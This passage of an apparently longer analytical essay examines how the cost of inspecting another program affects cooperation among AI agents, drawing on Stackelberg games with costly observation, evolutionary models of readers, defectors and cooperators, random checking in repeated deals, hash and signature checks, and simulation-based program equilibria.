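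In their version of a tournament, by contrast, the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort, as a long jumper sees the distance a rival has jumped. Luck affects the distance, so there is always something to learn, and the leader's advantage survives if looking is cheap enough. Similarly, Alice's inspection could predict the robot's move, which depends on a random draw, or reveal only the odds. But her position is worse than the lobbyist's, because Bob adjusts the odds until even the best robot she could find is worth nothing to her.

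Part of the trouble with contests may come from treating observation as all or nothing. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse lets the follower choose how precise a report to buy. If the leader is more likely to win and precision is cheap enough, a mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's full advantage and leaves the leader better off than free, perfect observation would.

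### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim on 120 economics students in Berlin, who played the game above for real money. Each student met a different anonymous opponent in each of five rounds. Leaders hid their choice in an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the report on the outside was true. One group had no noise, one had 1% and one had 10%. Another 22 people played ten rounds with 10% noise.

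| Noise | Rounds | Leaders who pushed, first round | Leaders who pushed, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well in the first round when the noise was large, but failed in later rounds. Followers mostly believed the report. When told that the leader had pushed, they competed in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that pushing worked and pushed more. The group with no noise ended up pushing less than the group with 1% noise, which Huck and Müller attributed mainly to boredom. The last rounds are compatible with the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens, but there were too few players to rule out much else.

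These students got their reports for free. *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Vardy, 2004) directly tests the effect of a price. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders in that experiment kept their advantage when observation was cheap and lost it when observation was expensive. This result matches common sense and contradicts the claim that every positive price has the same effect.

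People in a lecture room learned to trust the report, but a population of programs that copies whatever earns most might not. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also cite a theoretical study by Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag, which applied a range of evolutionary and learning processes to Bagwell's example and found that almost all of them led to the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

### Would capable agents make useful mistakes?

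In Morgan and Vardy's 2013 paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. These players follow a model called quantal-response equilibrium, in which they choose better options more often but still make mistakes. If the leader in Huck and Müller's game means to push but holds back by mistake 5% of the time, a follower who looks can detect those mistakes and earn 4.80 marks instead of 3.20 when they occur. Looking is therefore worth 0.08 marks on average. If it costs less than that, the follower looks, and the leader has a reason to push.

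Mistakes could help Alice too. Suppose she estimates the robot's odds by running it 1,000 times. Her estimate will have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a robot at exactly 83.3% will look unprofitable about half the time. If she takes her estimates at face value, as the Berlin students did with their reports, Bob has to leave a safety margin to be reasonably sure of passing. Even this small imprecision makes high stakes matter a great deal. Each percentage point of margin is worth $1,200 to Alice on the $100,000 loan, which is less than her fee, but $120,000 on the $10 million loan, which is sixty times her fee.

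More capable agents will probably make fewer of these mistakes. Foster's experiments showed that language models are bad at randomising unaided, but a program can randomise at exactly 83.3% with one line of code that calls a random number generator. A very capable Alice might also reason that she already knows Bob's odds and ignore her own estimate, which would bring back Bagwell's problem. She would do better with an agent that relies on its measurements.

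Capability does much less to remove doubt about what the other side wants. Alice can't be sure that the developer of Bob's robot is honest, and some developers may build robots that always cooperate. As in the last section, when the stakes are higher, an inspection is justified at a lower chance of honesty. On the smaller loan, the $2,000 fee is worth paying if more than one robot in ten is honest, even if the rest are worth nothing to her. On the $10 million loan, the threshold falls to one in a thousand.

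## A population of programs that read, trust or defect

Alice and Bob choose their strategies by reasoning about each other. In a market with thousands of programs, similar patterns can emerge without any reasoning if developers copy whichever program earns most. The argument that inspection costs matter for tiny deals relies on selection results that assume this kind of copying. A model with only three programs shows how most of these results work.

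### The three programs

Two programs meet at random and interact once. Each can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by a and raises the other program's by b, where b is larger than a. A defector never cooperates and an unconditional cooperator always does. A reader gives up c of its payoff to inspect the other program and, like FairBot, cooperates if that program will cooperate with it. The table shows the payoff to the program in each row.

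| | Meets a defector | Meets a reader | Meets an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0 | 0 | b |
| Reader | −c | b − a − c | b − a − c |
| Unconditional cooperator | −a | b − a | b − a |

In the notation used for Alice, the gain G is b − a and the loss L is a.

Let d, r and u be the shares of defectors, readers and unconditional cooperators. A reader earns the same as an unconditional cooperator, except that it loses c by reading in every deal and never loses a to a defector, so on average it earns ad − c more. A defector saves a in every deal but loses b whenever it meets a reader, so on average it earns a − br more than an unconditional cooperator.

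All three programs earn the same when both differences are zero. That happens when defectors make up c/a of the population, readers a/b, and unconditional cooperators the rest. The share of defectors is Alice's c/L again, and the share of readers, like her rate of testing, does not depend on the inspection cost. With b = 3 and a = 1:

| | c = 0.01 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 1% | 30% |
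| Readers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 65.7% | 36.7% |
| Average earnings per deal | 1.97 | 1.10 |

If every program cooperated without reading, each would earn 2 per deal. In this balance, each earns bc/a less, which is three times the inspection cost c in this example. The balance exists only if c is below a(b − a)/b, or 0.67. This is Alice's break-even formula with different letters.

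### Why the balance does not last

The standard equations for copying are the replicator dynamics, in which a program's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. For this model they are:

- growth of d = d[(1 − d)(a − br) − r(ad − c)]
- growth of r = r[(1 − r)(ad − c) − d(a − br)]

Whether the balance is stable depends on how a small change in each share affects the growth of both. These four effects form a matrix called the Jacobian. At the balance point, an increase in d changes the growth of d by −adr and the growth of r by ar(1 − r). An increase in r changes the growth of d by −bd(1 − d) and the growth of r by bdr.

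The trace of the Jacobian, the sum of each share's effect on its own growth, is (b − a)dr, which equals c(b − a)/b. The determinant, the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, is abdru. Both are positive for any c above zero, so every small departure from the balance grows.

A disturbance grows in a spiral. When the share of defectors exceeds c/a, readers spread and drive it down. Once defectors are scarce, reading is wasteful, so unconditional cooperators replace the readers, and then defectors return in larger numbers than before. Near the balance point, each cycle makes the swings about 30% wider if c is 0.01, so a disturbance takes roughly nine cycles to grow tenfold. If c is 0.3, each cycle makes the swings about seven times wider, and tenfold growth takes little more than one cycle.

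From almost any starting mix of the three programs, the population ends up with defectors only. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a closely related model with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defectors also took over in that model when its version of the reader had any extra cost. When it had none, the population almost always settled on full cooperation.

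A population of defectors also tends to persist, because defectors earn 0 while a lone reader earns −c and a lone unconditional cooperator earns −a. This holds for any inspection cost above zero.

### Thirty times the stakes

Suppose b rises to 90 and a to 30 while c stays at 0.3. The ratios are now those of the cheap column in the table, so the balance has 1% defectors instead of 30%. It is still unstable, though the swings widen much less with each turn. When there are no defectors, an unconditional cooperator still gains 0.3 per deal over a reader by free riding, but the higher stakes make that a smaller percentage of earnings.

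The largest change is in how easily readers can spread in a population of defectors. A reader gains b − a only when it meets another reader, so readers displace defectors only once their share exceeds c/(b − a), which is 15% at the low stakes and 0.5% at the high stakes. In a population of 200 programs, that takes 31 readers at the low stakes and 2 at the high stakes. Biologists usually assume that new types arrive one at a time, and a single reader would fail at any stakes. But a software developer can release thousands of copies in an afternoon, so a threshold of 0.5% is not much of an obstacle.

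### Readers that exploit unconditional cooperators

Unconditional cooperators get a free ride only if readers cooperate with them. PrudentBot defects against them, because it cooperates only with programs that defect against defectors. If readers behave like PrudentBot, two entries in the payoff table change: a reader that meets an unconditional cooperator earns b − c, and the unconditional cooperator loses a.

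In a population of only such readers, each earns b − a − c. A newcomer that defects earns 0 and one that always cooperates earns −a, so neither can spread if c is below b − a, which is 2 in the low-stakes example. At c = 0.3, each reader earns 1.70, compared with 1.10 at the unstable balance among the kinder readers.

An exploiting reader's payoff exceeds a defector's by r(b − a) − c, however many unconditional cooperators there are. Once the readers' share r passes c/(b − a), they do better than both other programs and take over. Their share can also start below that threshold and rise past it, because readers and defectors both exploit unconditional cooperators and gradually replace them.

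Sobkowicz (2003) simulated a race of this kind in *Comments on evolution of cooperation*, with 10,000 players contesting a resource. "Doves" shared it, "hawks" fought for it, and "cooperators" shared within their own group but fought everyone else, paying a fee in every contest so that members could recognise each other. A single group of cooperators beats hawks once its share exceeds the fee divided by the cost of a fight, which has the same form as c/(b − a). In two of the runs, the fee was 1.5, a fight cost 4, and 92% of the players started as doves. Hawks took over completely in the run that started with 300 of them. In the run that started with 170, two groups of cooperators survived alongside the hawks and made up 39% of the final population.

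A simple tag would be an unsafe way for readers to recognise each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) studied strategies that dictate what the other player earns in a repeated game. Given a tag that let them recognise and cooperate with each other, these strategies beat defectors whenever they started as more than 20% of the population. But Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can imitate the tag or evolve other ways to defeat it. Imitation is harder if readers test behaviour. To pass PrudentBot's test honestly, a program has to cooperate with PrudentBot and refuse to cooperate with defectors, which it can hardly do without inspecting others itself.

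Free riding can return in another form, however. PrudentBot runs two searches to FairBot's one, and it cooperates with FairBot. If inspection lowers PrudentBot's payoff by 0.02 per deal and FairBot's by 0.01, FairBot earns slightly more in a population made up only of readers. FairBot therefore spreads, and it cannot keep out unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot could survive if unconditional cooperators kept appearing. It earns 1 more than FairBot from each one it meets, so it stays ahead as long as they make up more than 1% of the population.

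### Paying to recognise honest people

Economists developed these ideas to explain why honest and dishonest people coexist. In a 1987 article, Robert Frank asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* summarises his argument. If every cheat had a letter D on their forehead, cheats could deal only with each other and would die out. Because checking someone's character has a cost, some cheats survive, and the higher the cost, the more of them there are, as in the c/a result.

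According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank also argued in 1988 that scrutiny should increase with the losses cheats cause. In the three-program model, this is true only if losses rise relative to gains. If both rise in proportion, the share of readers stays at a/b. The same paper points out that investment in deception could grow along with the rewards for cheating.

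*Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) gives the fullest treatment of paid detection. Players meet at random, and each is equally likely to be the one who decides whether to trust or the one who can then reward or exploit that trust. Some players carry a detector that always identifies a trustworthy partner, and they pay for it in either role. For example, suppose refusing to trust earns 0.4, rewarded trust earns both players 0.8, and exploiting trust earns 1 and leaves the truster with nothing. The detector is then worth carrying only if it costs less than 0.1. At a cost of 0.02, 10% of players are untrustworthy and 33% carry detectors in equilibrium.

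In this model the population circles the balance forever, getting neither closer nor farther away, and trust never dies out. One reason is that players without detectors cooperate only conditionally. They know what share of people are trustworthy and stop trusting when it falls below half, which leaves the cheats nobody to exploit. The few players with detectors keep dealing with the trustworthy, whose numbers then recover. This requires a small, constant inflow of new players with detectors, which Güth and colleagues assume. Their results also hold with imperfect detectors that are accurate enough. If a detector is right 80% of the time, the highest cost worth paying for it falls from 0.1 to 0.06.

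The cycling disappears if players decide when to use the detector. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, describe a version in which only trustworthiness evolves. Players buy information when the population is mixed enough to make it worth buying. With the numbers above, that is when between 10% and 90% are trustworthy. A population that starts below 10% loses all trust, because occasional mistaken acts of trust benefit cheats more than trustworthy players. One that starts above 10% settles at 90%. If the stakes were ten times higher and the detector cost the same, these limits would be 1% and 99%. Capable AI agents seem closer to this version than to the three-program model, since an agent can estimate how common defectors are and decide before each deal whether to read the other program.

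All these models treat the cost of detection as fixed. *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness* (Güth, Kliemt and Napel, 2006) suggests that it may depend on how common each type is. Rare types are easier to spot because people talk about them, whereas detection may be too costly when both types are common. If so, the cost would be highest when a population most needs readers.

### When it pays to refuse a deal

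In the three-program model, two defectors who meet lose nothing. In many real deals they would waste time or damage each other, which would give an advantage to a reader that refuses to deal.

Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Reentrant phase transitions and defensive alliances in social dilemmas with informed strategies*, built this into a simulation. It included ordinary cooperators and defectors, plus informed versions of each that gave up 0.3 points to learn the other player's strategy. Informed cooperators refused to deal with defectors, while informed defectors exploited cooperators and avoided the penalty for mutual defection. Up to 16 million players sat on a square grid, and each played its four nearest neighbours. Each player then compared its total score with a random neighbour's and usually copied that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had scored higher.

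Informed cooperators survived across the whole range of payoffs that Szolnoki and Perc mapped. They beat defectors, defectors beat ordinary cooperators, and ordinary cooperators beat informed cooperators because they didn't pay for information. On a large enough grid, this cycle was at different stages in different places, so the overall shares stayed steady. Informed defectors could replace ordinary defectors in the cycle, but not when information cost more than 0.64.

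Defectors cannot keep readers out in this game because a lone reader among them loses only the inspection fee, while defectors lose more than that by dealing with each other. If the harm from mutual defection grows with the size of the deal and the fee does not, high stakes can prevent the population from getting stuck in defection.

Raising the reward for defection made defectors rarer and informed cooperators more common. This surprised Szolnoki and Perc at first, but it fits the formulas above, where a higher a means fewer defectors (c/a) and more readers (a/b).

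### Small populations and the role of chance

The replicator equations describe an infinite population without newcomers. Both assumptions matter a great deal for readers.

Toupo and colleagues let programs occasionally mutate into a different type. Their reader was tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. For some combinations of cost and mutation rate, the population cycled indefinitely from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back, with substantial cooperation during the cycle. A single mutation route between any two of the strategies was enough to produce these cycles.

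Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found the same cycle in finite populations, where luck affects who gets copied. They also found that the population could spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat, even though universal defection was the only equilibrium in which anyone who switched would do strictly worse.

The three-program model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 programs and a developer compares its program with a random other one. It switches with 50% probability if the two earn the same and with 73% probability if the other earns one unit more per deal. New types appear rarely, and each is equally likely. With b = 3, a = 1 and c = 0.01, a single reader takes over a population of defectors about 9.6% of the time, because reading becomes profitable once chance has produced a few copies. A single unconditional cooperator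 takes over a population of readers only 1.6% of the time, compared with 1% if it had no advantage, since earning 0.01 more barely affects who copies whom. Once unconditional cooperators have taken over, a single defector displaces them 64% of the time. The population therefore consists of readers for long periods and of unconditional cooperators only briefly.

The effect of raising the stakes depends on how developers compare programs. The table shows the share of time the population spends in each state.

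| | All defectors | All readers | All unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3, a = 1, c = 0.3 | 97.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Stakes 30 times higher, same c, developers compare earnings in money | 44.2% | 44.3% | 11.5% |
| Stakes 30 times higher, same c, developers compare earnings in percentages | 13.7% | 84.3% | 2.0% |

Developers who compare amounts of money can still notice an advantage of 0.3 however large the deals become, but the advantage becomes smaller in percentage terms as the stakes rise, so developers who compare percentages are less likely to notice it.

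Chance determines which programs spread when the advantage, multiplied by the population size and the strength of selection, is well below one. The strength of selection is how sharply copying responds to a difference in earnings. In the last row of the table that product is about one, so luck still has a large influence. With 10,000 programs instead of 100, the product is about 100, and readers dominate the population only 36% of the time. A tiny inspection cost can therefore be important in a market of ten thousand agents even if it is irrelevant among a hundred. The mutation rate also matters, and *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) notes that all these settings affect whether cooperation evolves in such simulations.

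Small differences in earnings may also have no effect on copying. Sobkowicz let groups grow or shrink only when their earnings differed from the average by more than a set fraction, on the grounds that luck hides smaller gaps. When that fraction was 50%, the population stopped changing with doves, hawks and cooperators all still present.

Having few inspectors for many inspected parties can also cause problems. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's police-and-offenders model, a very small group of inspectors changes its behaviour much faster than the large group of citizens. If crime starts below the level at which inspecting is worthwhile, all the inspectors stop before crime has had time to rise. Crime then takes over because no active inspectors remain for the others to copy. If crime starts above that level, all the inspectors inspect and crime dies out. A market in which a handful of firms check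 programs for everyone else might be similarly fragile, unless the firms can start checking again without an example to copy.

### What gets copied among AI agents

Published models differ in which results players compare when deciding whom to copy. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, a player looks at the result of a single encounter, so players are tempted to copy an offender who got away with it. Szolnoki and Perc's players compare their totals from four games. Neither process is much like a company choosing software, and what developers of AI agents will copy in practice is an open question.

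Earnings per deal is the measure closest to the theory, but the result depends on whether unsuccessful encounters are counted. At the balance with c = 0.3, all three programs earn 1.10 per encounter. Defectors earn this from only 37% of their encounters, because in the rest the other program turns them away or defects too. They earn 3 per successful deal, compared with about 1.57 for readers. Ranking agents by profit per completed deal would therefore put defectors first even when they earn no more per encounter than the others.

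A developer who looks at total profit may reach a different decision, especially if the program's deals vary greatly in size. Suppose that a program makes a million small deals a month, with b, a and c worth 3, 1 and 0.3 cents, and that 1% of its partners are defectors. Reading every partner costs $3,000 and prevents $100 in losses. If the program also makes one deal a month in which a defector would take $1 million, skipping that inspection costs $10,000 a month on average. A program that always reads is then worth $7,100 more per month than one that never does, but in 99 months out of 100 the program that never reads comes out $2,900 ahead. A developer who copies last month's best earner will therefore usually pick a program that earns less on average. A program that reads only before the big deal does best on average, and in those 99 months it earns almost exactly as much as the program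 that never reads.

A developer's market share also affects its incentive to keep its programs reading. A small developer whose programs stop reading saves the whole fee, while others suffer most of the damage when defectors multiply. A developer whose programs make up half the market would bear about half of that damage, so it has a reason to keep them reading. Its programs could also recognise each other with almost no effort.

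The result might be similar even if firms choose agents for reasons other than earnings, such as safety, regulation or bundling with other software. Berninghaus and colleagues compared models ranging from fully deliberate choice to blind selection and found qualitatively similar outcomes, including an equilibrium without trust. They add that only evidence about actual behaviour, not the similarity of outcomes, can show which process is at work.

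Exempting only some programs from selection can be enough to change the outcome. In the three-program model, defectors earn less than unconditional cooperators whenever readers make up more than a/b of the population. If caution or regulation kept just over a third of the programs reading in the example above, defectors would die out, and the rest could trust everyone without inspecting them.

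## Repeated dealings in which checks become rarer

In the three-program model, two programs meet once, so a reader pays the full inspection cost in every deal. Many agents will deal with the same partner hundreds or thousands of times, which makes inspection much cheaper per deal. Suppose an inspection costs $2 and a bad partner would cost the agent $1 per deal. The inspection is never worth buying for a single deal, but over 1,000 deals it costs only 0.2 cents per deal. It is then worth buying if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the partner is bad and the agent would not otherwise notice.

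An agent can also check a few deals at random and stop doing business with any partner it catches cheating. Such a check usually looks at what the partner did in a deal and may not involve reading its program.

### How often to check

A partner that cheats once gains an extra g, but if caught it loses future business worth V to it. If the agent checks each deal with probability p, the partner's average loss from being caught is pV, so cheating leaves it worse off on average when p is above g/V. With g = $1 and V = $100, checking just over 1% of deals is enough. At $2 per check, that costs about 2 cents a deal, compared with $2 for checking every deal.

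The partner, like Bobble, must be unable to predict the checks. Checks that miss some cheating must be more frequent, so if they catch only 80% of it, the rate must be 1.25%.

| Gain from cheating (g) | Future business (V) | Price of a check | Share of deals to check | Cost per deal | Cost as a share of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | $2 | 1% | 2 cents | 2% |
| $100 | $10,000 | $2 | 1% | 2 cents | 0.02% |
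| $100 | $10,000 | $200 | 1% | $2 | 2% |
| $150 | $100 | $2 | No rate is enough | – | – |

Raising g and V together leaves the checking rate unchanged. As with Alice's test, higher stakes make the cost of a check negligible only if that cost doesn't rise with the stakes.

The last row shows a large one-off gain. A partner that can suddenly take $150 will give up $100 of future business to get it, even if it is certain to be caught. Alice would notice her missing money without paying for a check, but Bobble would still gain $125,000 by taking everything. Honesty would be worthwhile only if Bobble expected more than five further deals at $25,000 each. V is also lower if a partner can come back under a new name.

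The condition fails in the same way near the end of a relationship. If the partner earns 50 cents from an honest deal, V is $100 with 200 deals to go, so checking 1% of deals is enough. With 20 deals to go, the agent must check 10%, and with two to go, it must check every time. Nothing deters cheating in the final deal. If both sides know which deal is last, the agent will refuse it, which makes the previous deal the last one, and so on back to the start. Most models avoid this by assuming a fixed probability that each deal will be followed by another.

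The agent also needs a reason to keep checking. If the partner always behaves, checking gains the agent nothing, and the partner can't see whether the agent has stopped. *Repeated games with observation costs* (2003) treats this as the central difficulty, but proves that players can still come close to full cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma if observation costs are low enough. *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2002) shows that public announcements also make a wide range of cooperative outcomes possible.

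A shared protocol can set the checking rate in software. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) proposes such a protocol for decentralized networks that run AI models. It cites earlier work showing that in most existing decentralized systems, the computers that validate transactions do best by cheating some of the time. The proposed protocol has a single equilibrium, in which every computer is honest.

### When strategies that stop checking spread

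Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied occasional checking in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds on average. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, and checking the other's move costs 0.25.

Tit-for-tat gives up some of its payoff for this information in every round. A "trust-based cooperator" plays tit-for-tat until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber the partner's defections by three. It then cooperates unconditionally and checks only 25% of the time, but returns to tit-for-tat if it finds a defection. A "trust-based defector" cooperates up to the same threshold and then always defects. The population can also contain unconditional cooperators and defectors.

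When two trust-based cooperators play each other, each checks about 15 times in 50 rounds and earns 0.93 per round, compared with 0.75 for two tit-for-tat players. Trust-based cooperators were the most common type when a check cost up to about 0.3. Above that, unconditional defectors became the most common, but adding the two trust-based strategies increased cooperation even when a check cost about as much as cooperating.

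Han and colleagues then multiplied the payoffs while keeping the cost of a check fixed. In games of 20 rounds, trust-based cooperators did best at moderate stakes. At 1,000 times the original stakes, they almost disappeared and trust-based defectors dominated. In longer games, the cooperators succeeded at much higher stakes.

The checking cost isn't what stops the cooperators here, so this result doesn't contradict the idea that high stakes make checking costs irrelevant. The payoffs imply that even if checks were free, in a population of only trust-based cooperators and trust-based defectors, the cooperators would earn more only once they made up about 30% of the population. In 50-round games the threshold is about 9%. The players also compare absolute payoffs rather than percentage differences, so at 1,000 times the stakes a lone cooperator's small disadvantage becomes decisive.

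The model also makes betrayal more damaging than it needs to be. In a 50-round game, a trust-based cooperator loses 4 points to about four betrayals before it catches a trust-based defector. It then loses nearly 11 more points to checks during the remaining rounds of mutual defection. An agent that could leave would avoid most of these losses.

### How rare is too rare?

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that cutting the later checks from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 50-round game above, the deterrence condition requires a rate of only about 2%. But a trust-based defector defects as soon as it reaches the threshold, without considering the future business it could lose. At a 4% rate, an average of about 21 of its betrayals go undetected in 50 rounds. Rare checks can deter a partner that considers its future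 business and still be slow to catch one that cheats regardless. In the $1 example, a partner that cheats regardless would do so about 100 times before being caught at a 1% checking rate.

Another advantage of occasional checking is that it overlooks honest mistakes. A single accidental defection ends mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, but a trust-based cooperator often doesn't notice it. Perret and colleagues found that trust-based strategies helped most in the prisoner's dilemma when players made mistakes in 2 to 3% of their moves. In games with less temptation to defect, checking 4% of the time produced more cooperation than checking 25% of the time.

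Han and colleagues assume that defectors know exactly when their partners start checking less often, which they call the worst case for cooperation. An agent can make itself harder to exploit by keeping that threshold secret.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to people who use AI products over ten rounds. A safe product is worth 4 to a user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 from a user who adopts its product. Neglecting safety saves the developer 0.5 but incurs a penalty of 0.1. When checks were cheap, developers settled on safe products. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers stopped providing safe products, and users then abandoned the products.

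If every user tries the product, safety is the better choice for developers under these payoffs as long as at least about 11% of users check and leave when they find a problem. As with the readers in the three-program model, that share doesn't depend on the inspection cost, but each user would rather leave the checking to someone else. A penalty larger than the 0.5 a developer saves by skipping safety would make safety worthwhile even if nobody checked.

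### Buying a partner's reputation

An agent dealing with a new partner can use what others have learned about it, but someone has to pay to collect and share that information. In Suzuki and Kimura's *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (2013), a witness to each deal decides whether to pay to record and spread what happened. Witnesses gain nothing from paying, so those who don't pay earn more and replace those who do. In the simulations, a cost of just 1% of the benefit of cooperation was enough to prevent cooperation. Letting others judge the witnesses didn't help unless that judging was free.

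Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, avoid this by having everyone pay a central reputation system in advance. The system also reports who has paid, and those who pay refuse to help anyone who hasn't. In the notation of the three-program model, where cooperating costs a and gives the other b, a population of payers is stable if the fee is below

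(b − a)(1 − e)/(1 + e),

where e is the chance that an attempt to cooperate fails. With b = 3, a = 1 and e = 1%, cooperation tolerates a fee of up to 1.96, or 98% of the gain from mutual cooperation. If the payers still helped non-payers, any fee above zero would destroy cooperation.

The system can be hard to start even when the tolerable fee is high. At a fee of 0.3, payers need a share of about 15% to displace defectors, as readers did at the same cost. Refusing non-payers may also be hard to sustain. Some agents might pay the fee but still help non-payers, which could let free riding return. Sasaki and colleagues leave this case open.

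Competition between monitors can keep their fees down. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two monitors that sell information about players' reputations and can save money by guessing instead of observing. The fee settles at 1/α, where α measures how strongly clients favour the monitor that serves them better. With α = 10, b = 10 and a = 1, the fee is 0.1, about 1% of the gain from mutual cooperation. Cooperation lasts if enough players use the monitors at the start and clients respond to bad monitoring faster than they give up on conditional cooperation.

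The amount of observation needed also depends on the monitors' standards. Monitors that mark down every refusal to help can't sustain cooperation, because they also punish players for refusing to help cheats. A mild rule that excuses such refusals achieves more cooperation with less observation than a stern rule that also marks down anyone who helps a cheat. But a stern monitor's clients earn more when the two compete, so competition may favor the system that needs more observation.

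Real people also respond to these costs. In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, participants shared less information about their partners when sharing cost more and when they competed with each other.

### When the program changes after the check

A past inspection is useful only if the partner is still running the program that passed, but a developer can replace the program between deals.

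A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, can detect such a replacement because changing even one character of the file changes the hash. An agent can store the hash of a program it has inspected and compare it with the current program's hash before each deal at almost no cost, so one $2 inspection can cover every deal made with that version.

However, the partner could send the hash of the inspected file while running a different one. Some processors can sign a report of which program they have loaded, which helps if the agent trusts the hardware. A hash also covers only the files that went into it, so it misses new instructions or changes to a model that the partner calls on another company's server. A program can also change its behaviour without changing its code. A trust-based defector is the same file before and after it defects, so a matching hash is reassuring only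 if the original inspection would have found the rule that makes it defect.

Signed versions let others accept updates from a known developer. The developer signs each release with a secret key, and anyone can verify that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the update is safe, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. But the signature does make the developer answerable for the program, so V can include the developer's business with all its customers. A malicious update could also cheat all those customers at once, which raises g too.

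Inspecting each new version can catch harmful updates that checking a signature would miss, but every release has to be inspected and paid for again. At $2 per inspection, a version that lasts 1,000 deals costs 0.2 cents per deal to inspect, while one that lasts ten deals costs 20 cents per deal. Inspecting only the changed lines is cheaper, but it can miss harm caused by new code interacting with old code. An agent that keeps learning from its deals may have no fixed version to inspect.

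Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. A changed hash is a natural trigger for a new inspection, and occasional random checks of behaviour can catch what the hash doesn't cover. Tomašev and colleagues also call for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as financial trades. Before a deal big enough to break the deterrence condition, an agent would need to inspect the other agent's current version, instructions and tools, and make sure that none of them can change until the deal is complete.

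## What reading another program costs an AI agent

In a theoretical model, the inspection cost can be set to any number. Measured prices range from less than a cent for a short script to more than a dollar for a smart contract, depending mostly on how thorough the inspection has to be.

### Programs that run each other

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Oesterheld's program runs its opponent, but with a small probability e it cooperates outright, which keeps two such programs from running each other forever. The chain of runs ends at the first copy that cooperates outright, and every earlier copy then cooperates too. The chain takes 1/e runs on average, so raising e from 5% to 50% shortens the average from 20 runs to two.

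A large e saves computing but also gives defectors more free cooperation. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector (5, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma above). A program that always defects gets T with probability e and P otherwise. It does no better than a cooperator if e is at most

(R − P)/(T − P),

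which is 1/2 with these payoffs. A program that defects at random is harder to deter. If e is 1/2, a program that defects half the time earns 3.125 on average, slightly more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Deterring such programs also requires e to be at most (2R − S − T)/(R − S), or 1/3, so the average chain has to be at least three runs long. With the payoffs of the three-program model (b = 3 and a = 1), both limits are 2/3, and an average of 1.5 runs is enough.

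These limits depend only on the ratios between payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 1,000 doesn't lengthen the chain. The cost therefore stays fixed as the stakes rise, and becomes negligible when they are high. It does depend on what is being run. Three runs of a short script cost almost nothing, but three language model decisions at 10 cents each cost 30 cents.

The method works much less well in groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players, each copy has to run two others, so each run leads to 2 − 2e new ones on average. The expected number of runs is infinite unless e is above 1/2. With eleven players, e would have to be above 90%, and a program that cooperates without running the others nine times in ten does little to deter defectors.

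### When computing time reduces the payoff

Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) penalizes running time differently. It multiplies each player's payoff by δ^t, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes and δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that value, a player loses 0.1% of its payoff if its program runs for a billion steps and 63% if it runs for a trillion.

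This cost is a share of the stakes, so it grows in proportion to them. A billion steps cost $1 when the payoff is $1,000 and $10,000 when the payoff is $10 million. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, reading the other program and then cooperating is better than immediate mutual defection only if reading takes fewer than about 1.1 trillion steps. That limit is the same whether a point is worth a cent or a million dollars.

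Fortnow still proves that cooperation can survive if δ is close enough to 1. The programs in the proof first compare the other program's code with the text they expect, which takes few steps. Only if the texts differ do they run the other program and choose the reply that lowers its payoff most. The long inspection therefore works as a threat and uses no computation time as long as everyone submits the expected program. The familiar drawback is that a program written to cooperate still gets punished if its wording is different.

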